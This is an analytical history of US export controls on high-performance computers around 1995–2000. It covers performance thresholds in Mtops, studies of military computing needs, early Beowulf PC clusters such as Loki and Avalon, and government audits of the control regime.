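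Later government statements support the same conclusion. In about 1999 the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that industry analysts expected tens of thousands of 2,000-Mtops systems to be available within months. It also expected single chips above that rating by early 2000. According to GAO, the President announced in August 2000 a licence threshold of 28,000 Mtops for countries such as Russia and China. A threshold is a policy decision and doesn't measure controllability, but officials are unlikely to have chosen 28,000 if they thought they could still control 16,000-Mtops machines.

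The forecast that makers would join shared-memory machines (SMPs) into larger systems was also right. *The marketplace for high performance computers* (1999) describes how SMPs replaced massively parallel machines in the lower and middle parts of the market in the mid-1990s, and then became the basis for new cluster designs at the very top. Nextgov's *Super challenger* (1998) names Silicon Graphics and IBM among the companies building high-end systems this way. This was a problem for the control regime because the computers that set the lower bound had also become the building blocks of the fastest machines.

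### Market traits and actual leaks

A survey of this kind can show that a computer is small, cheap, numerous and easy to upgrade, but not that anyone has smuggled one or that a weapons laboratory has secretly added processors to one. The auditors later raised this as part of their complaint that the study lacked empirical evidence.

There was little direct evidence about how often owners illegally upgraded their computers. When GAO asked government agencies about diversions, they produced no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines. This is only weak evidence that upgrades were rare, because officials who visited after a sale confirmed where a computer was, not how its owner used it. A better test would have been to visit a random sample of Challenge owners and count the processors.

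The best-known violation of the period involved 17 computers shipped illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The survey described machines escaping control through dealers and resale, but in this case the seller broke the rules, which can happen with any computer, however easy it is to track.

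Looser export rules then made it harder to study whether strict controls would work. According to GAO's *Computer Export Controls*, the United States approved 4,092 high-performance computers for export to China, Russia and other sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999. China accounted for 1,924 of them. Only 141 of all these exports required a licence. Buyers who could get a machine openly had little reason to smuggle one, so a lack of smuggling in those years is weak evidence of whether stricter controls would have worked.

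### Rating a computer by what its user can make of it

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, extended the 1995 method and traced the same trends further. Faster microprocessors had made powerful computers cheaper and smaller, and better interconnects had brought more products onto the market. More open designs had made machines easier to expand. Buyers could find new and used systems by mail order and through third-party sellers.

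The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the study lists three factors that determine which computers can be controlled: how much a machine depends on the maker's support, how varied computer designs have become, and how far a machine can scale. Compared with the six factors of 1995, these put less emphasis on where a computer is and more on what its owner can do with it without help. *HPC Export Controls* (Wolcott, Homer and Goodman, 1998), a short magazine article published that November, also covered the subject for computer scientists.

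The upgrade problem had meanwhile grown worse. Reinsch told the Senate that a user could buy a system rated well below 2,000 Mtops, or even below 1,000, and expand it to 5,000, 6,000 or more. On some models, the owner could add processors without switching the machine off, and the system software adjusted automatically.

The 1998 study considered a simple remedy of rating each computer at its end-user attainable performance. This is the highest level the user could reach by upgrading it, whatever its configuration when sold. In the earlier example, the exporter of a two-processor machine would have to declare 4,200 Mtops instead of 530. According to GAO's summary of the study, the change would remove the worry that owners were upgrading machines without the exporter or the government knowing.

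Upgrades would not affect the licensing decision, because officials would assume that every buyer of a small machine was going to fill the chassis. They would no longer need to know how many processors a machine contained, which Cray and Silicon Graphics had been unable to tell them.

Rating servers by their attainable performance would greatly increase the number of controlled sales if the threshold stayed the same. Most buyers of a $128,000 server never wanted a million-dollar one, but they would need the same licence. Makers also sold the small versions in the greatest numbers, often through dealers, so these were the hardest to track. Attainable performance therefore works best with a threshold above the lower bound. Easily upgraded servers are then uncontrolled in every configuration, and controls apply to machines that are still hard to obtain and run without the maker.

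The method depends on who can carry out the upgrade. A massively parallel design might grow a hundredfold, but its large configurations usually required a lot of work by the maker. If officials counted every upgrade the design allowed, they would treat a modest research computer as one of the fastest in the world, but if they counted only what an owner could do alone, they might rate the same machine only slightly above its original performance.

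At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing in September 1998, GAO's witness asked the government to evaluate a similar option, reviewing computers at their "highest scalable" level. He also suggested looking at physical changes to machines bound for countries such as Russia and China, so that nobody could upgrade them beyond the permitted speed. These changes would let makers keep selling small versions without a licence for the full one. However, they would remove the easy expansion that had attracted many customers, and they would not stop a buyer from networking several modified machines.

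## Surveys of military users: how much computing the applications needed

The upper bound depended on facts such as the smallest computer on which someone could design a submarine. Sales brochures don't list such facts, so Goodman and colleagues searched the Defense Department's database of computing projects and interviewed the people who ran the programs.

### Asking for the least computer that would do

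The database covered about 700 applications, from fluid dynamics and structural mechanics to radar signal processing. The department's High Performance Computing Modernization Office had compiled it to plan purchases, so it seldom showed the least computing power a project needed. To find that, the researchers had to ask each team, and they had time to interview only a small fraction of them.

Users found it hard to say how much computing their applications needed. Scientists nearly always feel that their present computer is barely adequate, and they soon outgrow a new one. The users were accustomed to arguing for more computing power and had seldom considered how they would manage with less. The authors warned that the answers could be rather subjective.

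The answers for four aircraft show how much the interviews mattered.

| Design project | Computer used (Mtops) | Estimated minimum (Mtops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 | about 240 |
| F-22 fighter | 958 | 189 | 5 |
| A later strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 | 1.4 |
| A competing design for the stealth bomber | 189 | 189 | 1 |

Senior scientists at Lockheed, which designed the F-117A, thought a DEC VAX minicomputer would have been just powerful enough for their needs. The bomber team used the same model of mainframe as the F-117A's designers but thought nothing smaller would have worked. So no standard discount could convert the power of the computer a project used into the power it needed. Yet the study charts the "minimum" requirements of some 600 research and testing applications, far more than interviews could have covered. Most of those values presumably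 came from the database and are probably too high.

The researchers also had to convert the answers into Mtops, a unit hardly anyone outside export control used. Most users answered in Mflops. The researchers looked up a computer's Mtops rating when they knew its exact model and configuration, and otherwise estimated it.

The estimates were roughest when a user gave a sustained speed, the rate a program actually achieves, because Mtops measures a theoretical peak. For one missile-tracking system, the study doubled 6,500 sustained Mflops to get 13,000 Mtops. But the Cray C90s that produced the military's weather forecasts sustained 3,000 Mflops on weather programs and had a rating of 10,625 Mtops, a factor of 3.5. Doubling their sustained speed would have given 6,000 Mtops, below the study's upper bound of 7,000, even though their actual rating was well above it.

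### Nuclear weapons and codebreaking

Nuclear weapons and codebreaking were the main justification for controls on computers during the Cold War. The authors concluded that by 1995 the basic work in both fields needed so little computing power that no one could control access to it.

A personal computer was more than enough to design a simple nuclear weapon. The Energy Department told the researchers that workstations of about 1,400 Mtops could run "fairly robust" weapons simulations. More advanced designs required at least 1,500 Mtops, still well below the lower bound of about 4,200. They also required data from nuclear tests. Without that data, probably no computer on the market would have been enough.

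The most demanding task in codebreaking was trying every possible key. Clusters are ideal for this because each computer can search its own share of the keys without exchanging data with the others. A country with modest means could hope to read messages sent in one foreign cipher system. The study concluded that codebreaking could no longer justify a control threshold.

### The applications behind the upper bound

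For conventional weapons research, the authors found that computers below the lower bound could handle more than two-thirds of the applications for which data were available. Of the rest, about 5 per cent needed 7,000 to 8,000 Mtops, and a smaller number needed at least 10,000. These shares are hard to reconcile, because the authors also wrote that very few applications fell between 4,000 and 7,000 Mtops. That leaves most of the remaining third unaccounted for, unless "more than two-thirds" was closer to nine-tenths.

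The applications they described individually give a better idea of what the upper bound protected.

| Application | Estimated minimum (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| Infrared tracking of cruise missiles from a ship | 7,400 |
| Rapid mapping from radar images | 8,000 |
| Modelling the sea floor for sonar in shallow water | 8,000–9,600 |
| Tactical weather forecasts on a 45 km grid | More than 10,000 |

Even the lowest of these figures was tentative. The authors wrote only that 7,400 Mtops "might be minimally sufficient" for the infrared system, and they expected it to need about 13,000. The computing needed for weather forecasting depended on how much detail a commander wanted. A workstation of about 200 Mtops could run a global forecast on a 120 km grid.

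Military operations generally needed more computing power than research because the results had to arrive in real time. The study reported that virtually all the operational applications it examined required at least 7,000 Mtops, most required more than 10,000 and many more than 20,000. Its own examples do not support this. The computers then used for battle management were rated between 100 and 1,000 Mtops, and a new Air Force system for missile-launch warnings used servers rated at 1,700. The high figures seem to be for demanding systems still in development rather than the equipment most units had.

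Software sometimes mattered more than hardware. The American military's communications network in the Gulf ran on workstations of roughly 20 to 50 Mtops. It was inadequate in late 1990 but worked efficiently by the ground attack of February 1991, entirely because of better software.

### What could run on a cluster

The authors also estimated that about two-thirds of the research and testing programs they examined could run "at some level of adequacy" on clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers. This is separate from their estimate that single computers below the lower bound could handle two-thirds of applications.

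One team was developing new sensors to detect submarines without using sound. A typical job ran overnight on an Intel Paragon, a massively parallel machine. On a cluster of workstations, it would have taken up to two weeks and given less accurate results. The Americans considered this unacceptable, but a navy with no other way to develop such a sensor might have been willing to wait.

Clusters failed more clearly at weather forecasting. In one experiment, researchers ran a forecasting model on up to 16 IBM workstations connected by ordinary Ethernet. The workstations had a combined 640 Mtops, at about 40 each, which was more than the 500 of a single-processor Cray. They still took four times as long as the Cray, and adding workstations beyond the eighth helped little. The researchers calculated that even a network 100 times faster would have brought the cluster to only half the Cray's speed.

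Submarine designers used a 16-processor Cray C90, rated at 21,125 Mtops, to model how sound travels through a hull and the surrounding water. Each run took 10 to 20 hours, and they needed at least 2,000 runs, or two to five years of computing. The program did not divide well among processors. On a machine at the lower bound, the same work would take roughly five times as long, so the study concluded that a country of concern had little chance of repeating it on uncontrolled computers. But the study did not discuss whether a buyer could split the runs among several such machines. If many of the runs were independent, the total time would have been much less of an obstacle.

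The authors were not always consistent about which programs suited clusters. They wrote that programs for recognising targets in radar images could be converted to run on very large clusters, but in their summary they listed the same kind of work among applications that could not readily be adapted. The estimate of two-thirds is therefore best read as a rough judgment.

### Radar images from a drone

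Imaging radar on a drone shows why some military users could not replace a powerful computer with a cluster. A synthetic aperture radar combines echoes that it collects along its flight path, which gives a small antenna the sharpness of a very long one. A computer turns the echoes into a picture in three steps:

1. It rearranges the measurements from a polar grid, based on angle and distance, into a square one.
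2. It applies a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which produces the basic image.
3. It removes the blurring caused by the aircraft's own movement, which takes the most computation.

Together these steps take 500 to 1,500 operations per pixel. The planned Tier 2 drone had to process strips of 1,500 by 150,000 pixels, covering a width of 50 km. Each strip has 225 million pixels and so takes between 110 and 340 billion operations.

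The computer must process each image strip in the time the drone takes to fly over it. Each pixel covers about 33 cm across the strip. If the pixels are square, the strip is 500 metres long, and a drone flying at 100 metres per second passes over it in five seconds. Processing it in that time requires a sustained speed of between 22,000 and 68,000 Mflops. The study's own estimate was 50,000 Mflops, converted to about 80,000 Mtops, which is 19 times the lower bound. This was at the high end for drones. Systems already in use needed about 10,000 Mtops, and another planned drone needed 16,000 to 20,000.

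Much slower machines could produce the same kind of picture, though parallel computers of roughly 400 to 2,500 Mtops took tens of minutes to make a useful image. A country that could wait could therefore have recorded the echoes and processed them on the ground. But live images from a distant drone required a computer on board, because processing the data there cut the amount the drone had to transmit by a factor of eight to ten.

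A cluster would not have fitted on board. Radar aircraft of the time used display workstations of 172 Mtops each, so reaching 80,000 Mtops would have taken about 465 of them, even if connecting them caused no loss of performance. According to the study, such aircraft could spare only a few kilowatts for computing. With three kilowatts, each workstation would have had to run on about six watts. Vibration could also have loosened the many connections between them. Honeywell was developing a compact version of the Paragon that packed about 8,000 Mtops into a cubic foot, so 80,000 Mtops would have needed about ten cubic feet.

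Moving the data was another obstacle. The Fourier transform works along every row of the image and then down every column, so each computer needs data from all the others. At eight bytes per pixel, one strip contains 1.8 gigabytes. A shared network of 100 megabits per second would take 144 seconds to move it once, but the whole job has to finish in about five seconds. A switch that gave each computer its own link would have greatly reduced this delay, but it would not have reduced the computers' size or power use.

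Towed sonar needed even more computing power. The Navy was developing a system in which a ship pulls several lines of underwater microphones that together produce about two billion bits of data per second. Processing this in real time would take an estimated 120,000 Mtops or more. Massively parallel machines were a poor substitute because they achieved only about 10 per cent of their peak speed on this kind of work.

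### The 1998 catalogue

For their 1998 study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer compiled a much longer list of specific military applications. GAO counted 172 that had run on computers of up to 28,000 Mtops, the licence threshold the President set for Russia and China in August 2000. His report to Congress mentioned only 22. Forty-seven of the 172 had run on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 Mtops, the range that the new threshold had just freed from licensing.

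The catalogue recorded the computers people had used and warned against reading these as requirements. A slower machine might also have solved a given problem, and one with a higher rating might have failed. A type of problem might not appear at some performance level even though computers at that level could solve some version of it.

This caveat matters especially for the 47 applications near the top. The 16-processor Cray C90 falls in that range, at 21,125 Mtops. In 1995 it was so common among the world's fastest installations that Goodman and colleagues described a "bubble" at its rating, and at least seven of the applications they discussed that year used one. Some of the 47 may therefore fall in that range because American laboratories had bought that model, rather than because the work needed 20,000 Mtops.

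Government agencies also came to doubt that any speed separated military from civilian uses. Around 1999 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, reported that the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between levels of computing power based on their military usefulness. Later, when Cray asked the government to lift an import duty on Japanese vector supercomputers, the Defense Department commissioned another round of face-to-face interviews, in ten application areas. *Survey and Analysis of the National Security High Performance Computing Architectural Requirements*, the resulting report, concludes that the requirements depend at least on the application area. By 2004 a review by the Defense and Energy departments was focusing on the type of machine. According to the Federal Register, the agencies concluded that CTP did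 not distinguish cheap systems built from mass-market processors from specially ordered vector machines, which mattered more for national security.

### The missing foreign users

Both Stanford studies describe what Americans did with computers. Export controls are meant to affect what other countries can do, and American requirements are an uncertain guide to that.

The American figures could be too high for a country that can tolerate delay. The F-22's designers chose a Cray partly to save engineers' time, which matters less where engineers' wages are low. But the figures could also understate how hard a task would be elsewhere. American teams had decades of experience, test data and tested programs, and the Navy classified its sonar software so that a rival with the right computer would still lack the program to run on it. A country without these advantages might need more computing power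 than the Americans did, or might fail however much it had.

In 1998 the researchers wrote that they had asked the American national security community which countries could make productive use of high-performance computers, and for what, but had "received few answers". GAO found that year that officials at the Defense Department and other agencies had no information on how particular countries would use the computers to develop missiles or chemical, biological and conventional weapons.

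Nuclear weapons were the exception. In December 1997 a House committee ordered the Energy Department to assess the risk of exporting computers of 2,000 to 7,000 Mtops to countries such as China and India. The department finished its study in June 1998. According to GAO's summary, a computer's value to a weapons programme depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the country had good test data.

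| Country | What high-performance computers could add to its nuclear programme |
|---|---|
| China | The greatest potential benefit, particularly if all nuclear testing were banned |
| India and Pakistan | Better use of computers of 1,000–4,000 Mtops, thanks to data from their May 1998 tests |
| Russia | Less, because of its extensive testing experience, though computers could increase confidence in its stockpile |
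| A new nuclear state | Little, because personal computers are adequate for simple designs |

Test data therefore helped some countries more than others. India and Pakistan could do more with the same computers after their tests than before, while Russia had tested so much that it had less to gain. A single Mtops minimum for "nuclear weapons design" cannot reflect these differences.

The Energy Department thought that computers of 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops had become more useful to India and Pakistan, but Goodman and colleagues had judged that whole range uncontrollable three years earlier. The case for controls is stronger for China, but GAO's summary does not give the performance level at which China would begin to benefit. Without that figure, officials could not tell whether any threshold they could enforce would prevent the benefit.

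## Working machines: clusters built from ordinary PCs

Goodman and colleagues held that a collection of computers is only as controllable as its most controllable component. A typical cluster in 1995 consisted of ordinary workstations, ordinary network equipment and free software, none of which officials could easily control, so the authors had little doubt that most clusters were uncontrollable. They still left clusters out of the lower bound because slow networks limited the clusters.

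The evidence for this was thin. The main source was a draft paper by Timothy Mattson of Intel's supercomputer division, who had collected results from clusters of early-1990s workstations. Some clusters had beaten a single processor of a Cray C90 at ray tracing, molecular dynamics and seismic signal analysis. They could not compete with Intel's parallel machines on weather prediction, shallow-water models or large sparse systems of equations. Most programs sped up reasonably well on up to 8 to 12 workstations, and few gained much from more. Intel had a commercial interest in these results because it sold the competing machines, but the weather experiment described earlier also showed little benefit from adding workstations beyond the eighth.

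However, the study also cited researchers who had modelled how a program that tracks chemicals over the Los Angeles basin would run on 256 IBM workstations. They predicted that the cluster would beat both a 16-processor Cray C90 and a 256-processor Intel Paragon, but only if it had a fast network, a parallel file system and messaging software with very little overhead. If they were right, the limit of 8 to 12 came from the networks and software of the early 1990s, and both were improving.

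In January 1995 a technical advisory committee on computer exports suggested a method for rating clusters that assumed each workstation would run at 75 per cent efficiency. Goodman and colleagues thought this figure too optimistic for all but the most easily divided problems.

### The first Beowulf

By the time the study came out, engineers at NASA had already built a cluster from PCs, which were even cheaper and more common than workstations. Computing managers at the Goddard Space Flight Center had wanted a $50,000 machine for processing satellite data (Cohen, *Computing with Beowulf*, 1999). It had to perform a billion floating-point operations per second (one gigaflops, or 1,000 Mflops).

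Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker began sketching a cluster of mass-market parts in late 1993 and started the project in early 1994, according to Merkey's *Beowulf History*. They chose these parts because PC processors were improving rapidly and PCs cost much less than scientific workstations, as Ridge, Becker and colleagues explain in *Beowulf*.

The first Beowulf had 16 Intel 486 processors running at 100 MHz, connected by standard Ethernet at 10 megabits per second. It ran Linux, a free operating system that anyone could modify. Becker had already written Linux software for many kinds of network card, and he added channel bonding, which spreads a computer's traffic over several cheap networks at once. The cluster needed the extra capacity. Baker, Sterling and colleagues (2000) judge in *Cluster Computing White Paper* that a single 10-megabit network was barely adequate for anything but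 the most loosely connected work.

The machine reached about 50 Mflops on real programs, a twentieth of NASA's target. Two years later, groups at Los Alamos and at Caltech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory each reached one gigaflops for about $50,000. Their machines also had 16 processors, but used Intel's 200 MHz Pentium Pro and Fast Ethernet, which runs at 100 megabits per second. Most of the improvement came from the faster parts available on the PC market.

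### Why some problems stall

When the computers in a cluster work on one problem, they have to send each other results in messages. By 2000 most programmers handled these messages with the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard library with several free versions. Baker and colleagues report that MPI also ran on virtually every commercial parallel machine, so programmers could move their programs to a cluster without rewriting them from scratch. In 1992 Goodman and his Russian co-authors had considered system software perhaps the easiest part of a large parallel machine to protect, but anyone who used Linux and MPI could do without the manufacturer's system software.

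The speed of a cluster depends heavily on the ratio of computation to communication. Let *r* be the time that each computer spends calculating, divided by the time it spends exchanging data. If it cannot do both at once, the share of its time that goes to useful calculation is

$$E = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

When a cluster's computers spend as much time communicating as calculating, the cluster loses half its speed. To reach the advisory committee's 75 per cent, they must calculate for three times as long as they communicate. The ratio of calculation time to communication time also limits clusters of AI chips.

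Two hypothetical jobs show how much this matters. Each would take a single PC 10,000 seconds. The PCs perform 100 million operations per second, and a network switch gives each one its own 100-megabit-per-second link.

The first job consists of thousands of independent trials, such as testing possible keys to a cipher. Each PC works alone and sends back one megabyte of results at the end, which takes 0.08 seconds. With 16 PCs, calculation takes 625 seconds and communication takes 1.3 seconds, even if the PCs report one after another.

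The second job is a simulation of the atmosphere in 100,000 steps, each of which takes one PC 100 milliseconds. The programmer cuts the map into strips, one for each PC. After every step, each PC sends the edges of its strip to its two neighbours. Each edge is 40 kilobytes, which takes 3.2 milliseconds to send, plus a delay of 0.8 milliseconds, so the two edges take 8 milliseconds. With 16 PCs, each step takes 6.25 milliseconds of calculation and 8 of communication, so the PCs spend more than half their time on messages.

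| Number of PCs | Speedup on independent trials | Speedup on the atmosphere |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| 64 | 62.0 | 10.5 |

Each step of the simulation takes at least 8 milliseconds however many PCs the owner adds, so the second job never runs more than 12.5 times as fast as on one PC. Some early clusters used a hub, a cheaper device that lets only one pair of computers communicate at a time. Sixteen strips would then have to send their 30 edges one after another, which at 4 milliseconds each would take 120 milliseconds, longer than one PC would need for the whole step.

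A network ten times better, the low end of the advantage that Goodman and colleagues attributed to tightly coupled machines, would raise the speedup on 64 PCs from 10.5 to about 42. A bigger problem has the same effect. If the map is ten times as long, each strip becomes ten times as wide but its edges stay the same length, so the PCs do ten times as much calculation for each message. Faster processors spend a larger share of their time waiting, because they finish calculating sooner but the data takes just as long to arrive.

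### Loki, Hyglac and the HIVE

The two 16-processor machines of 1996 were Loki, at Los Alamos, and Hyglac, at Caltech. Hill lists their parts, down to the video cards, in *I'm Not Going to Pay a Lot for This Supercomputer!* Each PC had one Pentium Pro, 128 megabytes of memory and an ordinary hard disk. Loki's parts had a list price of just over $51,000, and Hyglac's just over $48,500. According to Warren and Becker, an equivalent system cost less than $30,000 by August 1997.

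Loki's best-known job was a simulation of galaxy formation with 9.75 million particles. Gravity makes every particle pull on every other, so calculating each pull directly would be poorly suited to a cluster. The programmers instead used a method called a treecode, which treats a distant group of particles as a single mass. Hill's totals imply that each particle needed about 2,700 calculations of gravitational pull per step, instead of nearly ten million. The method also reduced communication, since each computer needed only summaries of distant regions.

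Loki averaged 879 Mflops over the ten-day run, or $58 per Mflops. The simulation was part of an entry for the 1997 Gordon Bell price/performance prize, an award for parallel computing. In the judges' report, *1997 Gordon Bell Prize Winners*, Karp, Lusk and Bailey attribute that year's improvement in price/performance to getting more performance from each processor and reducing communication, and note that the entrants had not used the latest machines.

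Loki and Hyglac are also a small example of aggregation. At a conference in 1996, their owners joined them with $3,000 worth of network cards and cables. The combined machine reached 2.19 gigaflops on a problem with 10 million particles. Loki alone ran at 1.19 gigaflops in the early steps of its galaxy simulation, so adding the second machine nearly doubled the speed.

These results took skill. The free versions of MPI made poor use of Fast Ethernet, so the group wrote its own version with only the 20 or so most common functions, which nearly doubled the rate at which the computers could exchange data.

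NASA's HIVE, a larger Beowulf with 128 Pentium Pros, cost about $210,000. Cohen reports that it divided a large satellite image into regions of similar land cover in 1.4 hours. The same task took 1.8 hours on 512 processors of a Cray T3E, one of the leading supercomputers of the time. The comparison favoured the cluster because the program needed very little communication and the PC processors had more fast cache memory than the Cray's. In another project, a physicist tested 96 models of the universe, one per processor, in a little over a day. The same work would have taken an estimated three months on a single workstation.

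### Avalon

In 1998 a group at Los Alamos built Avalon, a cluster fast enough to rank among the world's leading supercomputers. Tech Monitor reported that the group proposed the machine at the end of February and had it running by April. The first version had 70 nodes and cost $152,000. The nodes ran Linux, were connected by Fast Ethernet, and used 533 MHz Alpha processors, the chip Cray used in the T3E. In September the group doubled the machine to 140 processors. The hardware and final assembly for this version cost $313,000, according to *Avalon*, the builders' own paper.

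The TOP500 list ranks machines by Linpack, a benchmark that measures how fast a computer solves a large system of equations. The smaller version has an entry on the list, so the two can be compared.

| | June 1998 | November 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 68 | 140 |
| Theoretical peak (gigaflops) | 72.5 | 149.2 |
| Measured speed (gigaflops) | 19.3 | 48.6 |
| Measured share of peak | 27% | 33% |
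| Number of equations | 30,464 | 62,720 |
| World rank | 314 | 113 |

Even on this benchmark, Avalon reached only a third of its theoretical peak, well short of the advisory committee's 75 per cent. The network was part of the reason, but a single processor rarely reaches its peak either.

The larger version was probably more efficient because it solved a larger problem. Doubling the number of equations multiplies the calculation by eight but the amount of data by only four, so the computers do more work for each message. When the same 140 processors solved a smaller system of 25,200 equations, they ran at half their best speed. The problem could not have been made much larger, because the equations in the record run filled about 31 of the machine's 36 gigabytes of memory.

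Avalon was slower on scientific work. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that the first version had simulated a shock wave passing through 60 million atoms. The run took more than 300 hours at about 10 gigaflops, roughly 14 per cent of the theoretical peak. The full machine later reached 29.6 gigaflops on a similar simulation.

Avalon was also used for codebreaking, the task that Goodman and colleagues had thought ideal for clusters. Route Fifty's *70 CPUs add up to big power* (1998) reports that it helped to crack a well-known elliptic-curve cryptography challenge. Harley (1998) wrote in a mailing-list post that June, *Avalon press release*, that the Beowulf software was "unavailable pending export control review" and passed on a rumour that the National Security Agency was responsible. If there was a review, it had little lasting effect. By early 2000, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory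 considered the software needed to build a cluster widely available.

Avalon's performance suggests that the 1995 decision to leave out clusters was a serious mistake. Anyone could have built a copy of Avalon from uncontrolled parts, and it ranked 113th in late 1998, far above the middle of the list, where the study had expected the lower bound to stay. Its measured speed of 48,600 Mflops was more than six times the 7,500 Mtops projected for 1997, even though Mtops ratings describe a theoretical peak. The study's caution that the comparison depends on the program still holds. Linpack suits clusters better than weather forecasting does, and a forecaster might well have preferred a good shared-memory machine of 7,500 Mtops.

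Builders could replace an ageing cluster with one made from better PCs. TOP500's *Los Alamos National Laboratory /CNLS* shows that Avalon had fallen to 363rd place by June 2000 as newer computers overtook it. Calvin University's *Microwulf* describes a later cluster that cost $2,470 and reached 26.25 gigaflops on a version of Linpack, which made it faster than the first version of Avalon for less than 2 per cent of the price.

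### Adding up to 28,000

In August 2000, when the licence threshold for Russia and China rose to 28,000 Mtops, the fastest mass-market processors were rated at 3,000 to 4,000 Mtops, according to GAO. If the ratings are added together, it takes eight processors of 4,000 Mtops to exceed the threshold, or ten of 3,000 Mtops.

The CTP formula would give a slightly higher number because it discounts additional processors. Neither number had legal force for a cluster.

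Both sums overstate what a cluster can do. GAO warned against multiplying the rating of one computer by the number in the cluster, because this leaves out the time the computers spend distributing tasks and exchanging intermediate results. Livermore estimated in February 2000 that clusters of readily available parts performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel machines with separate memories. Matching such a machine might therefore take three times as many processors.

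| Method | Processors of 4,000 Mtops needed to exceed 28,000 | Processors of 3,000 Mtops needed to exceed 28,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 8 | 10 |
| CTP formula | 10 | 13 |
| Plain addition, divided by three | 22 | 29 |

For a problem that divides well, this correction does little to make the threshold viable. Twenty-nine processors is fewer than the first version of Avalon had, and Livermore estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30 per cent to the price of the computers. Some networks designed specially for clusters cost much more, at about the price of a workstation per node by Baker and colleagues' estimate. For a problem like the atmosphere simulation above, the correction is too generous to the cluster. The 64 PCs have 64 times the theoretical speed of one but do the job only 10.5 times as fast, and adding more hardly helps.

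Some clusters had gone well past 28,000 Mtops before the government chose that limit. In May 1999, the Commerce Department's advisory committee on information systems reported that people had built clusters from readily available components that reached up to about 70,000 Mtops. Livermore confirmed the figure in February 2000, and it became prominent that December, when GAO used it to argue that the controls were ineffective.

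GAO does not name the clusters behind the 70,000 Mtops figure or explain how their ratings were calculated, but the figure seems plausible when compared with Avalon. If each of Avalon's 140 processors had a rating in Mtops equal to its peak in Mflops, the CTP formula would give about 83,000 Mtops for the whole machine, or about 55,000 with the formula's penalty for slow connections. The 70,000 figure therefore looks more like a discounted theoretical total than a speed a user could expect.

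GAO's report has photographs of a cluster at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, but doesn't give the speed of either. The Indian photograph shows that people were building clusters in a country subject to stricter export limits. It doesn't show whether they had reached 70,000 Mtops.

### Building a cluster and running one

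Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that the expertise to build clusters was available worldwide, including in China and India, but that running a cluster was harder than building one. A computing centre has to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data between the computers, their disks, the network and the archives. Supercomputer manufacturers supplied software that did much of this automatically. Without it, staff had to do the work by hand.

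*Bladed Beowulf*, a Los Alamos paper from 2002, describes a Linux cluster with 128 processors that took days, and arguably weeks, to install and configure. At first the technical staff had to attend to it every day. Baker and colleagues found in 2000 that tools for managing clusters were improving but that there was no standard set.

Small clusters could be very reliable. By September 1997, most of Loki's PCs had been running for more than four months without a restart, and Avalon's first version went six weeks without a hardware failure or a system crash. But failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. After the group replaced some faulty parts early on, Loki's only hardware problem in its first year was three failed cooling fans. If 1,000 PCs failed at the same rate, one would break down about every two days. A program that needed every PC for a month would almost never finish unless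 it regularly saved its progress, and in 1999 Sterling still listed software for this among the things large clusters lacked.

These difficulties would probably not have stopped a determined government. Livermore pointed out that they might matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap. They also depended on how many people shared the machine. A weapons laboratory that wanted to run one program for weeks at a time, as Los Alamos did with its shock wave, would have had much less scheduling to do than a national computing centre.

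## Audits: what government reviewers found wrong with the studies and the controls

In September 1998 GAO reported that the government had loosened its computer export rules on too little evidence. In December 2000 it reported that the rules did not work, because buyers could build powerful clusters from computers that needed no licence. GAO can appear to have reversed its position on whether fast computers could be controlled.

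### The evidence for "uncontrollable"

The 1998 audit concerned rules that took effect in January 1996 and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries, including Russia, China and India. Exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 Mtops to civilian buyers in tier 3 without a licence, but the limit for military and weapons-related buyers was 2,000. GAO examined how officials had chosen these limits and found that the 1995 study was the only source officials cited consistently. It did not try to work out where the limits should have been.

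GAO mainly objected that Goodman and colleagues had called computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops uncontrollable without demonstrating it. Their definition of controllability depended on what government and industry were willing to pay, but they did not estimate the cost. GAO also found their cut-offs, such as 200 to several thousand units, too vague to apply. GAO thought a realistic assessment needed actual data, an estimate of enforcement costs, and a comparison with other procedures that might extend control.

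When the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs discussed the audit, Senator Thad Cochran, who had requested it, also pointed out that if control depends on willingness to pay, a government can make any computer uncontrollable by refusing to spend money. Harold Johnson of GAO agreed that the definition could be read that way. A cost estimate would at least have let outsiders judge whether the price was reasonable.

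Part of the cost of inspections was easy to estimate. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department told the same hearing that a six-week trip to inspect 20 computers cost $30,000 to $40,000, or $1,500 to $2,000 per computer. American makers exported 220 computers above 2,000 Mtops to tier 3 countries between January 1996 and September 1997, so visiting each one once would have cost $330,000 to $440,000, not counting salaries. Visiting the 4,092 computers approved for sensitive countries by August 1999 would have cost $6 million to $8 million. These sums seem affordable for a national security programme.

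The harder problem was that visits achieved little, because embassy staff usually lacked the training to tell whether the owner had upgraded a computer or what programs it ran. China allowed no visits until it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998.

The separate limits for civilian and military buyers also required exporters to know which kind of buyer they were selling to. Some industry and government officials told GAO that companies could not reliably tell the two apart in China. Company records often did not help. One manufacturer sold through several resellers but reported only one of them, and another listed the "end use" of several computers as "resale".

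Officials also could not explain the 2,000-Mtops limit for military buyers. They told GAO that they had wanted to be conservative and that nobody had taken minutes of the interagency meetings. The limit was less than half the level that Goodman and colleagues considered uncontrollable. Officials had therefore ignored the study on this point, although GAO criticised them for relying on it despite its weaknesses.

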